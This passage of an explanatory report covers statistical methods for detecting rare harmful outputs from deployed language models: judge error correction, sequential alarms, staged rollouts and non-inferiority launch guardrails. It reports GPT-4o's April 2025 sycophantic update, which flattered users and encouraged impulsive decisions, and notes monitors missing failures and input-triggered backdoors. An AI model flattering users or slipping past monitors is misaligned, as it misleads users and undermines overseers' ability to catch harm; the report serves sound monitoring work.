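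Showing a judge the model's reasoning can change how often it makes each kind of error. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges mark answers to factual questions, with and without the reasoning that led to them. A small judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted about 50% of the wrong answers when it saw only the answers and 86% when it also saw the reasoning. With the reasoning, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted fewer wrong answers (8%, down from 29%) but rejected more correct ones (44%, up from 9%). If a similar effect holds for harm, a fair comparison between a model that shows its reasoning and one that hides it requires measuring the judge's errors on each.

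A developer can look for such effects by rewriting a sample of the old model's replies in the new model's style, keeping the substance the same, and running the judge on both versions. Any difference in flags between the two versions would then be due to style.

### Checking the flagged conversations

People can correct for false flags far more cheaply by reading only what the judge has flagged. The estimate becomes

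true rate = measured rate × share of checked flags that are harmful / recall

In the example, 8% of flagged conversations are harmful, compared with 0.01% of all conversations, so it takes far fewer checks to find harmful conversations among the flagged ones than in a random sample.

| Method | Human labels needed to estimate 1 in 10,000 to within 50% |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, with known recall | 1.9 million |
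| Random sample, no judge | 154,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 142,000 |
| Checking a random sample of flags, with known recall | 170 |

(All the methods that use a judge assume unlimited labels from it.)

Two-stage judging also helps comparisons. To detect a doubling in the rate of harmful outputs from one in 10,000, a team could run the judge on about 260,000 conversations per arm and have reviewers check every flag, about 600 in all. The judge alone would need roughly nine times as many conversations. If the reviewers don't know which model wrote each reply, a judge that wrongly flags one model more often no longer creates a false effect, because the reviewers discard its false flags in both arms.

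The reviewers can be fairly careless. A reviewer who wrongly confirms 2% of harmless conversations would produce 20,000 false positives in a million unfiltered conversations. If the same reviewer saw only the flagged conversations in the example, they would wrongly confirm 20 of the 1,000 false flags, which adds 22% to the 90 real cases.

The table's bottom row is so low because it assumes recall is known, and recall can't be estimated from flagged conversations alone. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions with customers. The judge reported no failures in one batch, but it caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that were present. *Catching One in Five* points out that a measured rate of zero puts no bound on the true rate unless independent human labels show what the judge misses. If recall were known to be 20% for individual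 conversations, a million conversations with no flags would rule out only rates above 15 in a million, instead of rates above three in a million.

Measuring recall properly requires searching the unflagged traffic. To show that the judge in the example catches at least half of the harm, people would have to read about 33,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful. In a comparison, they would have to do this for both arms, because a new model whose harmful replies are harder to recognise would otherwise look safer.

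Many teams test recall on invented examples instead. MagicSchool wrote 570 cases of severe failure, and its final judges flagged every case written to test them. Rohlfs and colleagues say this shows that the judges still react to blatant failures but doesn't estimate recall on real or borderline ones. The sets were also small. The smallest had 12 cases, so even a perfect score is consistent with recall as low as 73.5% on similar cases.

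### Asking the judge again

A second model could replace the human checker. If it had the same error rates as the first judge and its errors were independent, both would flag only one harmless conversation in a million. Requiring both flags would lower recall to 81%, and 99% of the conversations flagged by both would be harmful. But if the second judge repeated three in ten of the first one's false flags, 79% of the conversations flagged by both would still be harmless.

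Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 problems about whether one sentence follows from another, each with 100 human labels. All nine were wrong on 51 problems, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected under independence.

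The correction for repeated replies to one user also applies to judges whose errors are correlated. With an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, and that two judges which differed only in the random seed used to train them shared more errors than different models usually did.

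Panels don't always beat a good single judge. In Kohli's tests, the best model matched or outperformed the panel of all nine. A study of replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), also found that one judge slightly outperformed a jury. But Dobi and colleagues report that at Pinterest, a majority vote of three models had higher recall and fewer false positives than typical single models.

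MagicSchool used repetition mainly to remove false flags. It ran most of its judges up to five times on the same reply and raised a flag only if every run failed the reply. To save money, it stopped as soon as one run passed. Together with narrower instructions and different models, this cut the flags on the test cases from 4,002 to 88, of which 43 were correct. It is unclear how much of the gain came from repetition, because MagicSchool made all three changes together and tuned them on the same test cases. People also checked the two sets of flags in different ways.

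Requiring unanimity also lowers recall. If each run independently caught 90% of harmful replies, all five would flag only 59% of them. Rohlfs and colleagues accept lower recall for a queue that analysts read later, but say it would be wrong for real-time moderation. Lower recall does less damage when estimating a rate, provided the team knows the recall and it is the same in both arms.

### When experts disagree

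All these corrections assume that somebody can supply the right label. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies to users in serious mental-health situations, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two people labelling at random would agree 50% of the time if each labelled half the replies undesirable, and 68% of the time if each labelled a fifth undesirable, which is only slightly below 71%.

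More reviewers would help if the disagreement were random, but it may not be. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies using shared instructions. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. They explained their differences in interviews. One put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Averaging their ratings may therefore produce a judgment that none of them holds.

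Clearer rules can produce much better agreement among raters. Clinicians who used the detailed scoring guide in *VERA-MH* (2026) reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 on the safety of simulated conversations, and language-model judges agreed with them at least as well. Agreement was high partly because the guide narrows its questions and sets the order in which raters answer them. Rules like these make the rate of policy violations well defined, but a psychiatrist who disagrees with the guide will still think the rate counts the wrong replies.

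For rare harms, the disputed cases can outnumber the clear ones. Suppose that in a million conversations, three experts all call 20 harmful, exactly two call another 40 harmful, and only one calls a further 100 harmful. The harmful output rate is then 20 per million if the policy requires all three experts to agree, 60 if it requires a majority, and 160 if one expert is enough. No rate is more accurate than the others until someone decides which rule applies. Labelling more conversations would only narrow the interval around each rate.

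A comparison between models can still be valid when experts disagree about what counts as harmful, provided the same experts label both arms without knowing which model produced each response. The developer should then calculate the difference separately for each expert. If every expert finds more harm under the new model, the exact definition of harm matters little. But if the new model sends people to crisis lines sooner, an expert who puts safety first may find it less harmful while one who values engagement finds it more harmful. The sign of the average difference will then depend on who was on the panel.

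## How can a rollout be watched continuously without false alarms?

A developer that releases a new model wants to know within hours if it is more harmful than the old one, so staff will check the count of harmful conversations often. Ordinary p-values and confidence intervals are valid only for a single check at a time chosen in advance. Sequential tests stay valid however often the team checks, and they can detect a large rise in harm after only a few harmful conversations. The simplest ones require the normal rate of harm as an input, but that rate changes in live traffic, so it is safer to compare the new model with the old one running alongside it.

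### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose the normal rate is one in 100,000, the new model is no worse, and the team runs a one-sided exact test after each harmful conversation. A single harmful conversation among the first 5,000 is enough for a p-value below 5%. If the first one comes later, the second may still come early enough to look significant, and so may the third. The chance of at least one false alarm by the fifth harmful conversation is about 14%. Johari and colleagues note that a team that keeps testing indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

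Checking a standard test repeatedly as data arrive, which experimenters call peeking, produces more false alarms. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) measured this effect in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*. They simulated 100 experiments with identical arms and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per arm. At the 5% level, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised false alarms in 64 experiments and the Mann-Whitney test in 57, while a sequential test raised none.

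### A running score

The statistician Abraham Wald introduced the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) in 1945. It keeps a running score of how much better the data fit a raised rate of harm than the normal rate. Let p₀ be the normal rate and R the size of the rise the team wants to detect, such as 2 for a doubling. For a rare harm, the score is very nearly

(harmful conversations) × ln R − (all conversations) × p₀ × (R − 1)

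Each harmful conversation adds ln R and each conversation subtracts a little. The alarm sounds when the score reaches ln 20, or about 3.0.

The threshold comes from a betting argument. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each conversation being harmful, at odds that are fair if the normal rate is correct. With R = 2, a harmful conversation doubles the gambler's money and a harmless one shrinks it by about one part in 100,000. If the model is no worse than normal, the gambler can't expect to profit from any bet, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20 (Ville's inequality). The score is the logarithm of the gambler's money, so a threshold of log 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, however long the team watches.

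If harm has doubled to two in 100,000, the score gains an average of 2 × 0.69 − 1, or 0.39, per 100,000 conversations. It reaches the threshold of 3.0 after roughly 780,000 conversations. If harm has risen tenfold and the team set R to 10, the same calculation gives roughly 21,000. The true averages are higher because each harmful conversation raises the score in a single jump, which usually carries it past the threshold. In the tenfold case, one harmful conversation adds only 2.3, so the alarm needs at least two, which add 4.6. With this overshoot, the averages are about 840,000 and 27,500 conversations.

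| | Alarm set for a doubling | Alarm set for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Each harmful conversation adds | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Each 100,000 conversations subtract | 1 | 9 |
| Average wait if harm doubles | 840,000 conversations | Usually never sounds |
| Average wait if harm rises tenfold | 56,000 conversations | 27,500 conversations |

When only two harm rates are possible, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's, according to *Empirical Bayes Multistage Testing for Large-Scale Experiments* (2022). The table shows that the test can miss smaller increases when more rates are possible. An alarm set to detect a tenfold rise in harm sounds only about 14% of the time if harm doubles, however long it runs.

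### When the size of the rise is unknown

The mixture SPRT splits the gambler's stake among several values of R. If half goes on a doubling and half on a tenfold rise, either half can trigger the alarm by growing 40-fold. The threshold for each half rises from ln 20 to ln 40, so detection takes at most 23% longer than it would with the whole stake on the correct value. A developer would normally spread the stake over a continuous range of values.

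Johari and colleagues turned this test into always-valid p-values for a commercial A/B-testing platform. At any moment, the p-value is 1 divided by the most money the gambler has held so far. If that peak is $12, the p-value is about 0.083. A user can stop whenever the p-value drops below 0.05, and the chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%.

Their platform computes the stake with a normal approximation. For rare harms, this is even riskier than in a fixed-size test, because a sequential test starts evaluating the data when almost no events have occurred. The Poisson score above avoids this problem.

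The same reasoning gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remains valid however often the data are checked. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes an ordinary 95% interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at each sample size, from a 95% confidence sequence, which has a 95% chance that all its intervals contain the true rate. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), Howard, Ramdas and colleagues constructed such sequences for many kinds of data, with widths that shrink towards zero as data accumulate.

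To build a confidence sequence for a harm rate, the team runs a mixture test against every possible rate and keeps the rates that have not been rejected. If ten conversations in a million are harmful, the exact fixed-time interval is 4.8 to 18.4 per million. A confidence sequence whose mixture averages ten per million gives 3.4 to 22.3, which is about 40% wider.

Flexibility also reduces statistical power. Against a known normal rate, a single one-sided test after 840,000 conversations detects a doubling about 79% of the time. The sequential alarm set for a doubling detects it by then only about 64% of the time, and needs about 1.2 million conversations to reach 79%. But if harm has risen tenfold, the sequential alarm sounds after about six harmful conversations, while the single test isn't run until there have been 84.

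Johari and colleagues compared fixed-sample and sequential tests on more than 40,000 past experiments. When the fixed test had exactly the right sample size for the effect, the sequential test sometimes finished sooner but could also take two to three times as long. When the planner had misjudged the effect by 30% to 50%, the sequential test was usually much shorter. Planners are likely to make an error of that size when they estimate a new model's effect on a rare harm.

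### A rise that comes later

The score falls when nothing is wrong, so later problems take longer to detect. If the alarm is set to detect a doubling in the rate of harm, ten million normal conversations lower the score to about −31. If an update then doubles the rate, the alarm sounds only after almost nine million more conversations.

The usual remedy, introduced by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954, is to stop the score from falling below zero. This turns the test into a change detector, which *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends for models in service. It also changes the guarantee. Good stretches can no longer push the score below zero to offset later bad ones, so the monitor will eventually raise a false alarm. With a threshold of ln 20, false alarms would occur roughly every seven million conversations. Raising the threshold to ln 2,000 extends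 that interval to roughly 850 million, and the monitor would still detect a doubling of the harmful-output rate after about 1.8 million conversations.

### How many people are harmed before the alarm

If the new model doubles the rate of harmful conversations, it will produce about 17 of them on average before the alarm sounds, half of which the old model would have produced anyway. If the rate rises tenfold and the alarm is set to detect an increase that large, the average is about three. These counts don't depend on how many users have the new model, but a wider release reaches them sooner.

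A staged rollout gives the new model to a small share of users and then to more. This limits the harm done while people are still acting on the evidence. Suppose ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users have one conversation each, the team labels every conversation, and labelling the data and withdrawing the model take a day.

| Share of traffic on the new model | Wait for evidence of a doubling | Wait for evidence of a tenfold rise | Harmful conversations during the day's delay, if tenfold |
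|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 days | 6 hours | 11 |
| 1% | 18 hours | 35 minutes | 114 |
| 10% | 1.8 hours | 3.5 minutes | 1,100 |
| 100% | 11 minutes | 21 seconds | 11,400 |

A sensible rollout would start at 0.1% for long enough to reveal a disaster, then move to 1% for a few days to look for a doubling in the rate of harmful outputs. Ruling out a doubling at 0.1% would take weeks.

Labelling only a sample delays the alarm. If the team labels one conversation in 100, the alarm still needs the same number of labelled conversations, so about 100 times as many people will have had a harmful conversation by the time it sounds. That is roughly 275 people if the rate of harm rises tenfold and 1,700 if it doubles.

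### Sequential tests at Netflix

Netflix first gives new software to a small random group of users and a copy of the old version to a control group. Engineers call this a canary test. Lindon and colleagues found that developers were repeatedly running statistical tests designed to be run once, so the researchers built a sequential test to replace them.

In one case at Netflix, the new version made videos slower to start, and the sequential p-value fell below 1% after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped some devices from playing anything. Netflix logs an event each time a video starts, and the test compared the gaps between these events in the two arms. It detected the shortfall in video starts in 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues say that the earlier approach would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases.

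Video starts are extremely common, so these times are a poor guide to how fast a monitor would detect rare harms. The gap-based test also assumes that the pattern of gaps stays stable. Lindon and colleagues consider this reasonable for short tests on common events, but expect it to fail when events are rare, because usage changes over the hours or days that the test needs. They suggest comparing each arm's share of the events instead.

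### Vaccine safety surveillance

Vaccine surveillance is a closer parallel, because regulators look for rare harms in very large populations. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on the records of health maintenance organisations, adopted sequential testing in 2005. One early project combined data from eight health plans every week to monitor a new meningococcal vaccine for adolescents (*Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events*).

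Wald's test requires the team to choose R in advance, and a poor choice can delay or miss a signal. Kulldorff and colleagues addressed this in a 2011 paper on the maximised SPRT, or MaxSPRT. It uses whichever value of R best fits the data so far. If the normal rate predicts μ events and k have occurred, the score is

k × ln(k/μ) − (k − μ)

when k is greater than μ, and zero otherwise. Twenty events where ten were expected give a score of 3.9. Choosing R after seeing the data would be cheating at the gambler's table, so the simple ln 20 threshold no longer applies. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, analysts compute a threshold beforehand from the planned number of looks and the expected amount of data at each.

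The system found that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox raised the risk of seizures in young children, so doctors went back to giving the chickenpox vaccine separately. Voluntary reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, increased after the launch of the meningococcal vaccine Menactra, but the sequential analysis found no association between the vaccine and the syndrome.

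MaxSPRT also gave encouraging results in a test on drugs with known risks. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* reports that, in six years of data on about eight million insurance members, the method found the known harm for four of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs chosen as negative controls.

Rare harms still take a long time to detect. In simulations of a pandemic flu vaccine, *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* found that surveillance most often detected a rise in fever-related seizures after two months. Detecting a rise in the much rarer Guillain-Barré syndrome most often took six months, and surveillance missed the rise altogether in 10% of the simulations.

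### When the normal rate moves

Any calculation that assumes a fixed normal rate of harm will be wrong if that rate changes. Suppose a news event brings more distressed users to an assistant, and the rate rises by 50% under any model. An alarm set to detect a doubling is then certain to sound, after about eight million conversations on average, even if the new model is no worse than the old one. If the normal rate halves instead, a new model that doubles the risk will look no different from the old one before the change.

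Vaccine researchers ran into this problem while developing their system. They tested it on an older whooping cough vaccine that trials had shown to cause more seizures than its replacement, but the data suggested the opposite. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* explains that recorded seizure rates had been changing a lot over time, most likely because health plans had become better at collecting data. Even so, 78% of the 18 studies that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed used historical rates, and 44% used a comparison group from the same period (some used both).

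Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often vary more during one model's deployment than between deployments, so historical rates are probably a worse baseline for assistants than for vaccines. The remedy is to keep the old model running for a random group of users and compare it with the new model as events arrive.

The coin-flip test for comparing two arms has a sequential version. If the arms are the same size and the new model doubles the rate of harmful conversations, its expected share of them rises from one-half to two-thirds. The gambler's money is therefore multiplied by 4/3 whenever the new model produces a harmful conversation and by 2/3 whenever the old one does, and the alarm sounds when the money reaches $20. A change in the background rate affects both arms, so it changes how often harmful conversations occur but not the share expected from each arm.

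Ignoring overshoot, detecting a doubling this way takes about 53 harmful conversations, or 1.8 million conversations in each arm. That is more than twice the 780,000 needed when the normal rate is known. But in a staged rollout where the new model gets 1% of the traffic and the old one gets 99%, the test needs only about 790,000 conversations with the new model, because the large control arm gives a very precise estimate of the current background rate.

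The control conversations also need labels. Labelling nine of them for each conversation with the new model, instead of 99, raises the requirement to only about 890,000, so a developer can skip most of the labelling with little loss of speed. When the rollout moves to a new stage, the odds must change to match the new split.

### Late labels, repeat users and many categories

Labels for harmful conversations often arrive late or change on review. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, show how this can cause a false alarm in a sequential test. In their example, each adverse event has a one-third chance of falling in the 28 days after vaccination if the vaccine is harmless. Four events occur, and all fall in that window. The probability of that is 1.2%, so the test sounds an alarm. Someone then discovers that one of the four happened after the window. The probability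 of at least three of four events falling in the window is 11%, which would not have justified the alarm.

Silva and Maro solve this by setting stricter thresholds that allow for a chosen number of such errors. Many vaccine studies wait instead, and Gandhi and colleagues report that some delay each analysis by 12 weeks so that at least 90% of the data are complete. A developer can't wait that long during a rollout, but it can have people confirm each flagged conversation before it enters the score. The developer should also leave each conversation out of the total until it is labelled. Otherwise unlabelled conversations count as harmless, and the score falls even though harm may be rising.

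Repeated harm to the same user is a more serious source of false alarms. If the alarm is set to detect a doubling of the harm rate, five harmful conversations from one user among the first 47,000 are enough to trigger it. If all harm comes in runs of five but the overall rate is normal, the chance of a false alarm over a long deployment rises from about 4% to about 44%. Counting each affected user once prevents this, as long as the normal rate or the control arm also counts users.

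Early users can also be unrepresentative. Gandhi and colleagues cite the shingles vaccine Shingrix. Early in its rollout, surveillance signalled a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, but the raised risk did not last. They note that the first people to receive a vaccine tend to be at higher risk. Random assignment avoids this bias.

A developer usually monitors many kinds of harm. If twenty independent alarms each have a 5% chance of sounding falsely, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction allows each alarm only a 0.25% chance, a twentieth of the original 5%. This doubles the threshold from ln 20 to ln 400, so detection takes only about twice as long. Johari and colleagues prove that the correction works for always-valid p-values no matter when the user stops.

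Pooling all harms into one count avoids the correction but can hide a rise in one category. Suppose 20 equally common kinds of harm together affect one conversation in 100,000, and one kind becomes ten times as frequent. The total rises by 45%. Ignoring overshoot, a pooled alarm set for exactly that rise needs about 3.4 million conversations to detect it, while a separate alarm for the category needs about 850,000, even with the stricter threshold.

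Experiments on language models also show that pooled measures can miss localised changes. Li (2026) simulated a mild decline in quality confined to one topic in *Who Drifted*. A pooled monitor never detected it at any of three labelling budgets, but separate monitors for each topic did. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single overall score would have missed changes in models trained on subtly harmful medical advice, because the changes appeared only in certain aspects of behaviour.

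### Monitoring language models

Most published sequential tests for language models look for broad changes in behaviour. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024), an auditor gives the same prompts to a certified model and to the current version, then scores each reply for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier replies how to bet on the difference between the scores. When the winnings reach $20, the auditor rejects the claim that the models behave alike. A tolerance setting lets the auditor ignore small differences.

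Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open-weight models to varying degrees. With up to 2,000 replies per run, their test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and larger changes took fewer replies to detect. False alarms stayed below 5%. The test needs so few replies because every reply has a toxicity score and the whole distribution of scores moved. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 replies would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing at all in the replies to 500 ordinary prompts. They say that the test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a particular input activates.

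*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) extends prediction-powered inference to sequential tests. The method detected a drop in a deployed prediction model's quality that the same test missed with labels alone. For rare harms, the gain would again be small.

Continuous monitoring must also account for changes in the judge. Li's monitor has the judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. A change in the product can't affect those items, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. When Li replaced the judge with a newer version of the same vendor's model, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. After a switch to stricter scoring instructions that contaminated the main monitor, it was right in 110 of 120 runs. The common industry practice of rerunning an ordinary test on recent data raised false alarms on 75% of streams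 in which nothing had changed.

Li's items all have quality scores, so each rescoring is informative. When harms are rare, a tiny change in a judge's false positive rate can look like a doubling of the harm rate, and no labelled set of practical size would reveal it. A concurrent control protects better against such changes, because they usually affect both arms equally.

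## What should a guardrail on harmful outputs decide?

A guardrail can block a launch if the data show that the new model is more harmful, or block it until the data show that the new model isn't much more harmful. For common metrics, the two rules usually agree. For rare harms, the first rule lets almost every model through, because a small experiment gives little evidence either way.

### Why "no significant worsening" is too easy to pass

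Suppose one in 100,000 conversations with the current model is harmful, and each arm gets 100,000 conversations. The team will launch the new model unless a one-sided exact test at the 5% level finds that it causes more harm. Blocking the launch takes at least five harmful conversations across both arms, and if there are only five, all of them must come from the new model. A model that doubles the rate of harm will pass 98% of the time. With 10,000 conversations per arm, even a model that raises the rate tenfold will pass 99.7% of the time.

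The rule also rewards weak experiments. A shorter test or a judge that misses more harm makes a significant result less likely, so a team that is keen to launch has no reason to lengthen the test or improve the judge.

Spotify uses this kind of rule, which it calls a deterioration test, for metrics such as the share of users whose app crashes. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a deterioration is not, strictly speaking, evidence that none exists. They keep the test because it catches major regressions and doesn't require choosing a margin. That is a reasonable compromise for a metric with many events.

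AI developers often describe regressions in their offline safety tests as not statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) attributes several regressions, including one on sexual content involving minors, to natural noise for this reason. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports lower scores than GPT-5.4's on difficult prompts in six of nine categories, and describes most of these regressions as not significant. The failure rate on self-harm rose from 1.3% to 4.1%. If a threefold increase isn't significant, the test set is too small for the lack of significance to be reassuring.

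### Requiring evidence that harm has not risen much

In a non-inferiority test, the team first states a margin, the largest worsening it will accept. It launches only if the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely below that margin:

(treatment rate − control rate) + 1.645 × SE < margin

The 1.645 gives a one-sided error rate of 5%. Suppose the baseline is one in 100,000, the margin is one more in 100,000 (a doubling), and each arm has 1.2 million conversations. The margin is then 12 extra harmful conversations. If each arm produces 12, the upper limit on the difference is about 8, and the model passes. If the control arm produces 12 and the new model 17, the upper limit is about 14, and the launch has to wait. The model would have passed under the usual rule, because the difference between 12 and 17 is far from significant.

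If the two models are really equally harmful, the sample that gives the new one an 80% chance of passing is

n per arm = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p / margin²

which comes to about 1.2 million conversations. This is half the 2.4 million needed to detect a doubling, because the test is one-sided and a model that is no worse adds less noise. A safer model passes sooner: one that is half as harmful as the old model needs only about 410,000 conversations per arm. One that is 50% more harmful is still inside the margin, but needs about 6.2 million to prove it.

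A model that fails the test may still be as safe as the old one. The team can keep the old model, or collect more data if it planned for this by using a confidence sequence.

The requirement of 1.2 million applies when the margin is a number fixed in advance. If the margin is instead twice the rate observed in the control arm, the requirement rises to nearly 3 million, because the control arm's rate is uncertain too. The table compares the two rules using exact tests and this relative margin.

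| Conversations per arm | Launch rule | Equally harmful model launches | Twice as harmful model launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | No significant worsening | 99.9% | 98% |
| 100,000 | Interval excludes a doubling | 4% | 2% |
| 3 million | No significant worsening | 96% | 7% |
| 3 million | Interval excludes a doubling | 80% | 4% |

With enough data, the two rules lead to similar decisions. With too little, the first rule approves nearly everything and the second approves almost nothing, though the second at least makes the shortage of data obvious.

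### How large a margin?

Choosing the margin means deciding how much extra harm is acceptable, which no statistical method can determine. The margin is easier to judge as a number of conversations per week, so the table converts it for three invented categories of harm, assuming 800 million conversations a week and margins fixed in advance.

| Harm | Baseline | Margin | Extra harmful conversations a week at the margin | Conversations needed per arm |
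|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 1 in 1,000 | 10% rise | 80,000 | 1.2 million |
| Dangerous medical advice | 1 in 100,000 | Doubling | 8,000 | 1.2 million |
| Encouraging suicide | 1 in 10 million | Doubling | 80 | 124 million |
| Encouraging suicide | 1 in 10 million | 10% rise | 8 | 12 billion |

The most severe harms should have the narrowest margins, but they also tend to be the rarest, so those margins are the hardest to test. Using one absolute margin for every category would make testing feasible but allow too much harm. For example, a margin of one in 100,000 would allow the last category to become about a hundred times as common. It seems better to set each margin by severity and then see which ones an A/B test can check. For the rest, the launch decision has to depend on other evidence, and the team should say so instead of reporting that the guardrail passed.

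Relative margins can also compound. OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year. If each had been allowed to double the harm rate of the one before, the fifth could have had 32 times the harm rate of the original. Measuring every new model against a fixed reference rate prevents this.

Very large experiments have the opposite problem, because a model can be clearly worse and still pass. If each arm had 20 million conversations, with 200 harmful ones under the old model and 300 under the new one, the increase would be highly significant, but the data would still rule out a doubling. Schultzberg and colleagues recommend running both tests on each guardrail metric, partly to protect against margins that are too wide. Under Spotify's rule, a significant worsening blocks the launch even if it is within the margin.

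If neither arm produces any harmful conversations, the normal interval shrinks to zero and passes any margin, so the team should use the rule of three instead. With 300,000 conversations per arm and no harmful ones, the rule puts the new model's rate below one in 100,000, so it can't exceed the old model's rate by more than that. This doesn't bound the ratio between the two rates. The team should also suspect that the judge may be missing harm, because at a true baseline of one in 100,000, two arms of that size would both have no harmful conversations only 0.25% of the time.

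In small experiments, it is normal to see no harmful outputs in either arm. With 10,000 conversations in each arm, this happens 82% of the time if the models are equally harmful, and still 33% of the time if the new one produces harmful outputs ten times as often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that in its alignment tests, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability" across settings.

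### When every guardrail must pass

A developer that tracks ten kinds of harm needs ten guardrails. Schultzberg and colleagues show that non-inferiority tests that must all pass don't need the stricter thresholds statisticians usually apply when they run multiple tests. If a new model is unacceptable on one kind of harm, it passes the test for that harm at most 5% of the time. It must also pass the other nine tests to launch, so its chance of launching by mistake is still at most 5%.

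When a launch depends on several guardrails, the tests should be corrected for the risk of blocking a good model. If each of ten independent guardrails has an 80% chance of passing an equally safe model, the chance that all ten pass is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Raising that chance to at least 80% requires each test to have a 98% chance of passing, because the allowed 20% failure rate is split across all ten. If the baseline rate is one in 100,000 and each test must rule out a doubling, this increases the sample needed from 1.2 million to about 2.7 million conversations per arm.

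In Spotify's simulations with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, a good change passed the full rule only 26% of the time without any correction. Making the tests stricter in the usual way raised this to 32%, and adding the power correction raised it to 86%.

A false alarm in any one deterioration test can block the launch. With ten such tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers each test's threshold from 5% to 0.5%. Even if every harmful conversation comes from the new model, a one-sided exact test then needs at least eight of them to reach significance. The correction therefore further reduces the guardrail's already low power to detect increases in rare harms.

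Schultzberg and colleagues observe that experimenters hesitate to make a metric a guardrail when it would need too large a sample. They argue that if people will consider the metric anyway, leaving it out of the formal rule only means they manage the risk badly. The rate of a rare harm is an extreme case of such a metric because estimating it takes a very large sample.

### Refusing more often

An assistant that refuses every request would pass every guardrail on harmful outputs, so the launch rule also needs a limit on refusals of legitimate requests.

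An A/B test can detect a rise in refusals much more easily than a fall in rare harmful outputs. Suppose a new model refuses 2% of conversations instead of 1%, and its harmful conversations fall from ten per million to five. With a million conversations per arm, the test measures the rise in refusals to within about 0.03 percentage points. The fall in harm, if the counts are exactly ten and five, has a p-value of 0.30. A team that acts only on significant results would see more refusals and no reduction in harm, and would reject a model that halves the harm. Whether the team should accept that model is a value judgement, because the model refuses about 2,000 more conversations for each harmful one it prevents.

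Sometimes a developer can make a model safer without making it less helpful. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer its safety policy allows, instead of either complying fully or refusing. OpenAI now plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessors in both. Those results come from deliberately difficult tests. When a new model is better on one measure and worse on the other, someone still has to set a margin for unnecessary refusals. An ordinary A/B test can check that margin because refusals are common enough.

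### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known guardrail failure involved a harm that was easy to see. In April 2025, the company prepared many versions of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety and tested them on some of its users. Users who received one version, known internally as HH, preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day.

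OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that such tests at the time measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The company also had experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, in what it called "vibe checks". Some of the staff said HH felt slightly off.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, managers chose to rely on good test results despite a few experts' unease.

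The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

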